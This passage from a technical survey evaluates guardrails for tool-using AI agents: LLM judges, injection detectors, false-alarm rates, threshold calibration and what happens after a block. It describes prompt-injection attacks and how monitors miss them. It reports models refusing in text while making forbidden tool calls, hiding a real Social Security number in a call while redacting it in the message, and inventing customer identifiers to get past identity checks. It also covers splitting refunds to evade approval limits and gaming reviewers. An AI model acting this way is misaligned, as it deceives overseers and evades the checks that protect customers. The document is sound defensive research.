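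The judges saw only the instruction, without the conversation or the tool call. A request to transfer money may come from a user or an attacker, and the sentence alone often doesn't reveal which. Ray also found that models from seven vendors agreed more with one another than with the benchmark's labels. Ray suggests that the models may have rated how risky an instruction sounds, while the labels record who wrote it, but human annotators would be needed to confirm this.

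The same judges did much better on some other tests:

| Judge | 60 hand-picked tool calls | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | above 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

AgentHarm contains only openly harmful tasks and harmless ones, and the InjecAgent test included only 17 harmless instructions. All three judges do very well on the hand-picked calls, even Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to guessing on two of the other tests. An administrator who tests a judge on a few dozen obvious cases could therefore easily choose a bad one.

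Larger models were not consistently better, but 132 instructions are too few to rank the judges. Ray compared 22 of the judges with Gemma 2 9B and found none that was reliably better and only one, Llama 3.1 8B, that was probably worse. Detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC would require about 270 to 2,000 instructions. AUC also averages over all thresholds, and judges with nearly the same AUC differed visibly at low false-positive rates, where a deployed check has to work.

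In these tests, Llama Guard 3 gave only a verdict of safe or unsafe, so it had no threshold to adjust. On the hand-picked calls, it caught 85% of the violations and flagged 9% of the harmless calls. On AgentDojo, it caught 54% of the attack goals and flagged 10% of the user tasks. Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful content covers only some of the rules an agent must follow. For example, sending a customer's order history to a stranger breaks the shop's rules, but the message contains no violence or hate speech.

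The wording of the prompt affected the weak judge, Llama, much more than the good ones, Gemma and Qwen. Across three wordings, Llama's AUC on AgentDojo fell from 0.65 to 0.50, while the AUCs of Gemma and Qwen varied by about 0.03.

### Telling the judge who gave the instruction

Ray built 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo tasks to test whether judges can use the source of an instruction. Both cases in a pair contain the same tool call and the same two pieces of text. In one case, the instruction to make the call comes from the user and the other text comes from a tool. In the other case, the sources are swapped, so nobody with authority has asked for the call. A judge that reads only the call must give both cases the same score.

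| Judge's size | Unauthorised case scored higher | Same score | Authorised case scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0 | 123 | 0 |
| 3 billion parameters | 15 | 108 | 0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 116 | 6 | 1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always gave the unauthorised call the higher score, and the smallest model never did. These results don't give a detection rate, because a judge can score the unauthorised call slightly higher and still leave both scores below the threshold. The test also uses a simpler rule than real work requires, that only the user can authorise anything. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a supplier's email, the agent can legitimately take instructions from that email.

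In the shop example, the judge of `refund(5127, 40)` should therefore receive the customer's message and the delivery note, each labelled with its source. The labels have to come from the pipeline's own records, since anyone who can place an order can write in the note that the shop's manager approved the refund. The judge may also need earlier calls, because without them it can't detect that the same customer received a refund ten minutes ago. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, distinguishes checks that examine one prompt or reply from checks that examine a whole conversation.

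More context can also mislead a judge. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The models had to judge only the reply, so their verdicts should not have changed. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It hardly changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate templates for judging prompts and replies. A judge with this weakness could block the shop's polite refusal because the customer's message was abusive.

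### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

Most safety training and testing covers text, and it carries over poorly to tool calls. The evidence for this comes from tests of agents rather than separate judges, but Ray considers Llama Guard's weak result on AgentDojo consistent with this pattern.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked them for data that the rules of the field forbid them to retrieve. In about 17,400 trials, they recorded separately whether the model refused in its final message and whether it attempted a forbidden call. In one trial, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols and also queried patient records. Even when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation before every call, all six sometimes both refused and attempted a forbidden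 call, in a total of 219 of about 4,500 trials. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 trials and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they seem. The researchers scored the message that came after all the tool calls, so a model could have fetched the records, recognised what they were and declined to pass them on. In a third of the trials, a policy engine blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. If the model then said it couldn't help, that may have counted as a refusal. But in the other trials, the forbidden call ran, whatever the model wrote afterwards.

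In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) tested two models in a simulated system for financial transactions, first as chatbots and then with working tools, using the same prompts and rules. Neither model broke a rule as a chatbot, but they broke rules in up to 85% of cases when they had tools.

A verifier should therefore check the arguments of the tool call and not rely on what the agent writes about it. In some trials reported by Cartagena and Teixeira, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of a Social Security number in its message but put the real number in the tool call. A judge that read only the message would have found nothing wrong.

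### Harmless text that looks dangerous

Lek and colleagues tested safety models on two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. PHTest contains questions such as how to kill a mosquito. NotInject, described earlier, contains harmless sentences with trigger words. The last column of the table shows how well each model did on six benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless texts.

| Model | PHTest prompts flagged | NotInject sentences with three trigger words flagged | Average F1 on mixed benchmarks |
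|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.78 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 2.7% | 0.76 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12.1% | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| NemoGuard | 19.7% | 1.8% | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 23.0% | 2.7% | 0.85 |

The models that flag the fewest harmless prompts in PHTest also have the lowest F1, which suggests that they flag fewer prompts of all kinds. The clearest example is the largest ShieldGemma model, which flagged 2% of PHTest and had an average F1 of 0.36. LLaDA-Guard did better than expected from this pattern, but its developers ran the comparison. At the other extreme, the smallest Granite Guardian model flagged 72% of PHTest.

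NotInject caused far fewer false alarms. Each figure in that column comes from 113 sentences, so 2.7% means three false alarms, and the differences between these five models could be due to chance. A Granite model's false-alarm rate rose more clearly, from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three.

Results on prompts chosen to cause mistakes matter most to companies whose customers' ordinary requests sound dangerous. If the shop sold garden supplies, customers would ask every day how to kill slugs, and WildGuard's 23% would be closer to the shop's actual error rate than a figure measured on general chat.

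### Repeatability and audit

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same input, and its provider can replace the model behind it. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) rejected an LLM judge partly for this reason. They built a check for security operations centres, the teams that respond to attacks on a company's computers. Two language models drafted response plans for 200 real incidents from the financial sector, choosing from five actions, two of which (isolating a machine and restoring it) needed approval.

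The researchers considered enforcing the policy through the prompt alone, an LLM judge or fixed rules. They argue that a judge adds a second unpredictable decision to the first, which makes runs hard to compare, and that its verdict would also need an audit. Fixed rules return the same result every time and record which rule a plan broke. The researchers didn't run a judge for comparison, so this is an argument about design. The main rule in their test also suits code unusually well, because a program can look up whether an approval exists.

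Their results show that stating a policy only in a prompt is unreliable. Adding the same policy text raised the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans that broke a rule from 36% to 87%, but lowered GPT-5.2's share from 54% to 47%. These models were writing plans, not judging them, but a company that moves its judge to a different model should still retest the rule's wording.

The fixed rules removed 466 unapproved actions from 800 plans, and no plan lost an action that the human analysts had also taken. The second result is weak evidence in the rules' favor, because they could hardly have removed anything the analysts had done. The record of approvals for the analysts' actions came from a mapping of the tasks they had carried out, and the 431 restorations and 35 isolations removed exactly match the numbers that the models proposed and the analysts didn't take.

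Repeatability may also be less of a problem than argued, at least while the model stays the same. When Barbieri and colleagues ran the whole set three more times, the share of incidents with a violation stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. However, individual decisions can change even when the total is stable, and an auditor has to explain individual decisions.

A company can make its judge easier to audit. Ray set the models' temperature to 0, which reduces random variation, and in the source-swap test stored every raw reply with fingerprints of the prompt and the model. These records show what the judge decided, but the judge's written explanation is poor evidence of why. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which models' reasoning mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases.

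### Conditions that no rule can state

A language model is useful as a judge because some checks depend on conditions that no pattern or list can express. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs the account number in the bill, but an email that tells the agent to send money to some account before it answers the user is an injection. Both texts contain an account number and a request for payment, and they differ only in how they relate to the user's task.

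*ActGuard*, whose tests of small classifiers came up earlier, describes a system that asks a judge to make this distinction, but only about a few passages at a time. It works in five steps:

1. When the agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools that it may need next.
2. Before the next action runs, the software compares its tool with the prediction. An unexpected tool doesn't block the action, because the agent may have good reason to change its plan.
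3. The software splits earlier tool outputs into short passages and retrieves the five most relevant to the action. If the tool is unexpected, it keeps those that pushed the agent towards that tool. If the tool is expected, it searches for the source of the arguments, since an attacker may have changed only an account number.
4. The judge receives these passages and their neighbours, with the user's request, the proposed action and the full tool outputs as background. It can flag only the selected passages.
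5. If the judge flags a passage, the software masks it and the agent chooses its action again.

To measure how much a passage influenced the agent, a second language model estimates the log-probability of the chosen tool and of the most plausible predicted tool, with and without the passage. The score is the drop in the chosen tool's log-probability when the passage is hidden, minus the drop in the predicted tool's, with an adjustment for the length of the tools' names. Suppose the shop's agent predicted `send_email` but requests `refund`, and hiding the delivery note lowers the log-probability of `refund` from −0.2 to −3.0 and raises that of `send_email` from −2.5 to −0.3. The score is then 2.8 − (−2.2) = 5.0. The note goes to the judge because its score is above zero.

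The test used 560 attacks from the AgentDyn benchmark on an agent based on GPT-4o mini, with four different models as judge.

| Judge | Detection rate | Precision | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 51.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.5% | 69.0% | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.6% | 80.3% | 2.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.8% | 85.4% | 2.3% | 42.7% |
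| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 87.5% | 2.1% | 47.5% |

All four judges caught nearly all the injected passages, and attacks rarely succeeded with any of them. The judges differed mainly in precision. The more harmless passages a judge flagged by mistake, the fewer tasks the agent completed. GPT-4o mini had the highest detection rate, but the agent completed the fewest tasks with it as judge, fewer even than with no defence at all.

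Selecting the right passages matters as much as choosing the judge. On one part of the benchmark, 3.0% of attacks succeeded against the full system, compared with 12.5% without the retrieval step and 24.5% without the search for the source of the arguments.

The benefit also depends on how easily attackers can mislead the undefended agent. An agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash fell for only 5.4% of attacks without any defence. The system reduced this to zero, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 67.7% to 57.5%. Even if every task came under attack, a successful attack would have to do about twice as much harm as a failed task for the defence to be worthwhile, and far more if attacks were rare.

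## How many false alarms does a check cause once it runs on every call?

A check with a 1% false-positive rate can easily raise 14 false alarms for every real one, because harmful calls are rare. False alarms also add up over the many calls an agent makes in one task, so the check will wrongly block about 18% of tasks that take 20 calls. Running several checks on each call adds more false alarms, and it catches more attacks only if the checks miss different ones.

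### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that the shop's assistant makes 10,000 calls and that 10 of them return text containing an injected instruction. A detector with a 70% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 7 of the 10 injected results and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 7 in 107, or about 6.5%. In general, if a share π of calls is harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate, then

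precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Improving detection barely raises precision. A detector that caught all 10 injections at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 10 false alarms and raise precision to about 41%, even if detection stayed at 70%.

The argument comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), which applied it to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of interpreting a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If the software flagged 70% of the intrusion records and one in 100,000 harmless records, 58% of its alarms would be real. With one in 1,000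 harmless records flagged, only about 2% would be real, even if the software flagged every intrusion record. Axelsson assumed these frequencies, and the shop's rate of one injection per 1,000 calls is also invented. A company that doesn't know its own injection rate can't calculate its check's precision, but it can be fairly sure that precision will be much lower than on a benchmark where half the texts are attacks.

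Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms if precision was low. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it for intrusion detection.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve a coding agent's commands. A permission prompt for a harmless command is in effect a false alarm. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic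 was arguing for an automated replacement. Still, a shop that sends every flagged call to an employee shouldn't assume that the employee will examine the hundredth one properly.

### How false alarms add up over a task

If a check wrongly flags each harmless call with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n calls is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a check's false-alarm rate f is 1% per call and false alarms are independent, 18% of 20-call tasks will have at least one. Running four such checks on each call creates 80 chances of a false alarm and raises that share to 55%.

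| False-positive rate of each check | 20 chances | 80 chances | 200 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 27% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 18% |

To keep false blocks below 5% of tasks with 80 chances per task, each check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.06%. Few of the detectors described so far come close to that.

Liu's replayed tool calls can be used to test the formula. In the predictions below, n is the average number of outputs per task (3.5 on AgentDojo and 2.3 on τ-bench).

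| Detector and benchmark | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23.3% | 20.9% |

All five predictions are too high, for two reasons. One is that tasks differ in length, but the formula uses only their average length. If a detector flags 30% of outputs, it blocks 30% of tasks with one output and 88% of tasks with six. With equal numbers of each, it blocks 59% of tasks overall, but for the average length of 3.5 outputs, the formula predicts 71%.

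The other reason is that errors cluster within tasks. A detector that wrongly flags one format may flag several outputs of the same task, but it can block that task only once. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2's result is only 2 points below the predicted value, while Prompt Guard 1's is 20 points below. Clustering must explain most of such differences between detectors, since all of them screened the same tasks.

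The formula works much better for detectors that rarely raise false alarms. Six detectors flagged between 0.6% and 3.5% of the AgentDojo outputs, and the prediction for each was within one percentage point of the measured result. At such low rates, hardly any short task has two false alarms, so clustering makes little difference, though it could matter in tasks with hundreds of calls.

A low false-positive rate is also hard to measure. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Such a detector would wrongly block about 16% of 20-call tasks. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 independent harmless outputs with no false alarms.

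### What happens when any flag blocks the call

Many pipelines, like Temporal's recipe, block a call if any check flags it. Combining checks this way lowers the miss rate and raises the false-positive rate, by amounts that depend on how often the checks make the same mistakes. For example, if two checks each miss 20% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless calls, together they miss 4% and flag about 2% when their errors are independent. If they always make the same mistakes, the rates stay at 20% and 1%.

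| How the two checks' errors overlap | Attacks that both miss | Harmless calls that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same items | 20% | 1% |
| Independently | 4% | 1.99% |
| Never on the same items | 0% | 2% |

According to Ray, the combined miss rate is always at most the lowest miss rate of any single check. The combined false-positive rate is always at least the highest rate of any single check and at most the sum of the individual rates.

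In the worst case, both checks miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different harmless calls, so the shop still misses 20% of attacks and has twice as many false alarms. This could happen with two detectors that learned from similar attacks but wrongly flag different kinds of formatting.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used up to three classifiers to detect changes in the traffic that a safety classifier receives. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and adding the third detected no more. The false-alarm rate could rise with each added classifier, so the gain from the second might be smaller at a fixed rate. A simple way to cap the total false-alarm rate is to divide the permitted rate by the number of checks. Four checks with a combined limit of 1% would each get 0.25%. The combined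 limit holds regardless of how the checks' errors are correlated, but each check needs a higher threshold and therefore misses more.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

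k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18,

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. The items were not safety checks, so the figure of 2.18 may not apply to a guardrail. Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models from different vendors gave the same wrong answer in most cases where both erred.

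A pipeline can also require two checks to agree before it blocks anything, which reduces false alarms but misses more real problems than letting either check block alone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a design for its coding agent. A fast classifier, instructed to err on the side of blocking, examines each risky action. If it flags the action, the same model checks it again with more careful reasoning, and the software blocks the action only if the model flags it a second time.

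| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Real overstepping missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful actions are. If one call in 1,000 were harmful, the second stage would raise the share of flagged calls that are harmful from about 1% to about 17%.

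At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a classifier that examined 100 harmless actions in a session would have a 33% chance of blocking at least one. Anthropic therefore lets the agent continue after a block instead of ending the session. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a block. False blocks affected at most that share of sessions, and presumably a smaller one, since some of the blocks were probably correct. Gusto's figure may be lower than 33% because many calls, such as reading files, never reach the classifier.

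### The best trade-off that any rule can reach

A better rule for turning scores into decisions can sometimes reduce both kinds of error, but only up to a limit. Ray's Theorem 2 describes this limit by applying the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933. Let I stand for all the information that a check has before the call runs. The likelihood ratio compares how often that information occurs with violations and with harmless calls:

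Λ(I) = P(I | violation) / P(I | harmless).

The theorem concerns B\*(β), the lowest false-block rate that any rule based on I can achieve while missing at most a share β of violations. The rule that achieves it blocks every call whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff, and blocks with a suitable probability when the ratio equals the cutoff.

An invented judge with only three possible scores shows why.

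| Judge's score | Share of violations | Share of harmless calls | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Medium | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

Blocking the high scores catches 60% of violations and stops 1% of harmless calls. Blocking the medium scores as well catches another 30% of violations but stops another 9% of harmless calls, and blocking the low scores catches the last 10% but stops the remaining 90%. To reach any detection rate with the fewest false blocks, the shop therefore starts with the scores that have the highest ratio of violations to harmless calls and works down. To miss at most 10% of violations, it must block all high and medium scores, which stops 10% of harmless calls. To miss at most 25%, it can block the high scores and a random half of the medium ones, which stops 5.5%.

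If I is the full text of a call, the limit applies to every judge that reads only that text and to every combination of such judges. A combination can still outperform its members when each of them falls short of the limit. Ray averaged three judges' scores and got an AUC of 0.839 on AgentDojo, compared with 0.814 for the best single judge, but didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance.

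More information, such as the source of an instruction, can improve the best possible rule and never makes it worse, but it can mislead a particular judge. The theorem also covers only a single decision and assumes that blocking a call doesn't change what the agent does next.

### Certifying a miss rate from a few examples

The theorem doesn't tell the shop where to put its threshold, because the shop doesn't know the true distribution of scores. Conformal calibration sets a threshold from a sample of known violations and guarantees an average miss rate. Ray's version for a single call works as follows:

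1. Collect n violations of the kind that the check will face, and have the judge score each one.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, τ.
3. Multiply n + 1 by τ and round down to get a whole number k.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every call that scores at least that much. If k is 0, block every call.

The method assumes that the next violation is exchangeable with the n in the sample, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the next violation's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The check misses the violation only if its score is among the k lowest, which has probability k/(n + 1), at most τ. This bound holds whether the judge is good or bad and for any distribution of scores.

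Small samples make the method block everything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general form of the condition that a threshold must meet. For misses, it is

(n / (n + 1)) × (observed miss rate) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ τ.

The second term counts the next, unseen violation as a miss. Even if the check catches all n violations in the sample, the condition can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). A 5% target needs at least 19 violations, and a 1% target needs at least 99. With fewer, the only rule that meets the target is to block every call.

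Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, which has only 35 attack goals, using half of the goals to set the threshold and the other half to test it, so each half had 17 or 18. To meet a 5% target for missed attacks, all 23 judges had to block everything. At a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B missed 1.0% of the attack goals but blocked 78% of the harmless user tasks (95% interval, 66% to 90%). With so few examples, the lowest-scoring attack goal in the sample sets the threshold, and one that sounds innocent is enough to push the threshold below the scores of most harmless tasks.

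A judge that better separates harmful calls from harmless ones can meet the same guarantee with far fewer false blocks. On Ray's 60 hand-picked tool calls, with a 10% target, a Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters had a false-block rate of 58%, compared with 3% for one with 7 billion. Their miss rates were nearly the same, at 6.9% and 6.4%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the shop might have collected, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a miss rate well above 5%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a formula for a stronger guarantee. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the shop needs at least 59 examples instead of 19 (log 0.05 / log 0.95, rounded up), because a check with a 5% miss rate would catch 59 independent violations in a row less than 5% of the time.

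Calibrating each call separately takes far more examples when tasks are longer. Ray's Theorem 4 limits the chance that a violation gets through anywhere in a task of H calls to δ by calibrating each call to δ/H. For a 5% limit over 20 calls, the target per call is 0.25%, which requires at least 399 example violations. Ray also shows that calibrating on whole tasks removes the division by H, so 19 recorded tasks could be enough, but this requires the stronger assumption that those tasks are exchangeable with future ones. Both guarantees fail if attackers start writing injections that differ from the sample.

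### Setting a threshold from the cost of each error

A company that can estimate what each kind of error costs doesn't have to pick a miss rate arbitrarily. Let p be the probability that a call is harmful, given what the check knows. If a missed attack costs L and a false block costs w, blocking is the cheaper choice when

pL ≥ w(1 − p), or equivalently p ≥ w / (w + L).

This is a simple case of a rule that Ray derives, without the term for how a block changes the rest of the task. It can also be written with the likelihood ratio and the share π of calls that are harmful:

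Λ ≥ (w / L) × (1 − π) / π.

Suppose the shop uses the three-score judge for both refunds and emails, and one call in 1,000 is harmful. A false block costs 2 dollars of an employee's time. A fraudulent refund costs 50 dollars, the most the shop allows, while an email that leaks customers' data costs 1,000 dollars. The likelihood ratio needed to justify a block is about 40 for refunds and about 2 for emails. The shop should therefore block refunds only when the score is high, but emails when it is high or medium. These rules also give the lowest total costs over 10,000 calls of each kind.

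| Scores blocked | Attacks missed | False blocks | Cost for refunds | Cost for emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | $500 | $10,000 |
| High | 4 | 100 | $400 | $4,200 |
| High and medium | 1 | 999 | $2,048 | $2,998 |
| All | 0 | 9,990 | $19,980 | $19,980 |

For refunds, the best threshold saves only 100 dollars compared with no check, because the exact cap on refunds has already removed most of the possible loss. Running the judge could easily cost more than it saves. For emails, the check saves about 7,000 dollars.

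The shop shouldn't use a detector's score directly as p. A score that is accurate on a test set where half the texts are attacks is far too high for traffic where one in 1,000 is. A score of 0.99 on that test set corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99, which gives the same text only about a 9% chance of being an attack in the shop's traffic.

π is usually the least certain number, and it can change quickly. If a wave of attacks raised the share of harmful refund calls to one in 50, the required ratio for refunds would fall from 40 to about 2, and the shop should then block medium scores for refunds as well.

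## What happens to a task after a block, and what do checks cost to run?

After a blocked call, an agent can try another way to complete the task. OpenAI's coding agent finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time, but small open models in customer-service tests recovered much less often. A block can also lead an agent to commit a new violation, so a company has to test a check on running agents rather than on old logs. Coded checks add less than a millisecond to a call. Language-model checks add a few tenths of a second, and one set of designs that included them more than doubled token use.

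### Four responses to a block

Suppose a check blocks `refund(5127, 40)` because the shop has no record that the broken lamp came back.

| Response | In the shop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | The customer gets no reply | One false alarm costs the whole task |
| Ask a person | An employee approves or rejects the refund | The customer waits, and the employee may stop reading closely |
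| Drop the call | The assistant carries on without the refund | It may tell the customer that the money is on its way |
| Return the reason | The assistant asks for proof of return and tries again | The next attempt may also break a rule |

When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and lets it try again, with an instruction to look for a safer path rather than a way around the block, according to Anthropic. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, it hands over to the user, or ends the run if there is no user to ask. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, 20 independent false blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions. Denials that reach a limit therefore probably share a cause, such as an agent that keeps attempting the same forbidden action or a check that keeps making the same mistake.

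OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule for the company's coding agent, Codex, which after a denial must find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask the user. OpenAI also ends a run after repeated denials to make Codex less likely to game the reviewer.

Research systems limit retries too. In *OSGuard* (2026), the agent can revise a blocked action from the same state up to a fixed number of times. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), if the attempts run out, the call stays blocked and a person receives the full history. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), after a flag, the agent calls no tool if the request itself is harmful. Otherwise, it proposes a new call, which the guardrail checks again.

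A denial may not make clear what the user objected to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that an agent's workaround is welcome if the user objected only to one step, but overreach if the user objected to the purpose. For example, the shop's assistant could respond to "refunds above 100 need approval" by sending two refunds of 75.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what happens to whole tasks when a language model checks every action. They used the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs:

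- In the baseline, the model calls tools directly.
- In Triad, the same model also writes a plan before each action and then checks the action for general correctness.
- Triad-Safety is the same, except that the checking prompt also contains the company's rules.

When the verifier rejects an action, the agent receives the reason and can try up to three times per turn. The experiment ran each of 165 tasks three times with every combination of two models and three designs, for a total of 2,970 episodes. A task counts as complete if the database ends in the right state. It counts as safe if the agent also never changed data before verifying the customer's identity, acted without confirmation or used a made-up identifier.

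| Model and tasks | Completed: baseline | Completed: Triad-Safety | Completed safely: baseline | Completed safely: Triad-Safety | Tokens compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

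The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, but the highest safe completion rate in any design was 5.3%. The baseline did no better, so the checks didn't cause these low rates. The checks barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, and mostly failed to turn unsafe completions into safe ones.

The main reason is what Sah and colleagues call integrity leaks, in which the agent makes up an identifier to get past a required step. In one baseline episode, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task in an account the customer had never confirmed. GPT-OSS-20B made up an identifier in 93.7% of its retail episodes.

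The verifier could hardly have caught this search, because it was instructed to always approve tools that look up a customer. The 94.1% interception rate therefore probably leaves out most integrity leaks. Sah and colleagues propose an exact check instead, which would reject any identifier that didn't appear earlier in the session. In the shop, this would stop a refund on an invented order number, but not on one that an attacker had planted in a delivery note, because the planted number appears in the session.

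Sah and colleagues report recovery rates, the share of blocked tasks that the agent still completed, ranging from about 21% in airline tasks to near zero in retail. The near-zero rate is weak evidence because it covers only safety rejections, and GPT-OSS-20B had just three of those in retail. After policy rejections, retail recovery was between 6% and 17%. The models also failed most tasks even when nothing was blocked. Across both designs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of episodes without a rejection or tool error, 18.7% of those with only rejections, and 7.7% of those with both. Rejections alone made little difference in this comparison, though the episodes may also differ in difficulty.

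If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the software accepted the last one so the episode could continue. This happened in only 28 episodes, and the agent completed the task in one of them. More attempts would probably not have helped, because the verifier gave the same reason all three times. The rule suits an experiment, but in production it would let an agent carry out a forbidden action by attempting it three times.

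The token figures overstate how many tokens checking uses, because both Triad designs also add a planning step. Some episodes used far more tokens than average. For GLM-4-9B with Triad on airline tasks, the mean was about 130,000 tokens, but one episode in twenty used 355,000 or more.

### Do newer agents recover better?

Both models were small, and Sah and colleagues say larger ones may recover differently. OpenAI's figure for Codex suggests they do, although it comes from the company's internal use, where the tasks and denials are different.

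*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell the agent why a call failed. Its 45 rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, so the guard applies each written rule exactly. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, under three conditions: no guard, a guard that returned only a notice that the call had not run, and a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

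| | No guard | Denial without a reason | Denial with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

Denials without a reason caused a statistically significant drop in task completion (p = 0.007). The drop after denials with a reason was not significant (p = 0.21), but neither was the difference between the two kinds of denial (p = 0.13). The clearest benefit of giving a reason was that agents wasted fewer calls on repeated attempts.

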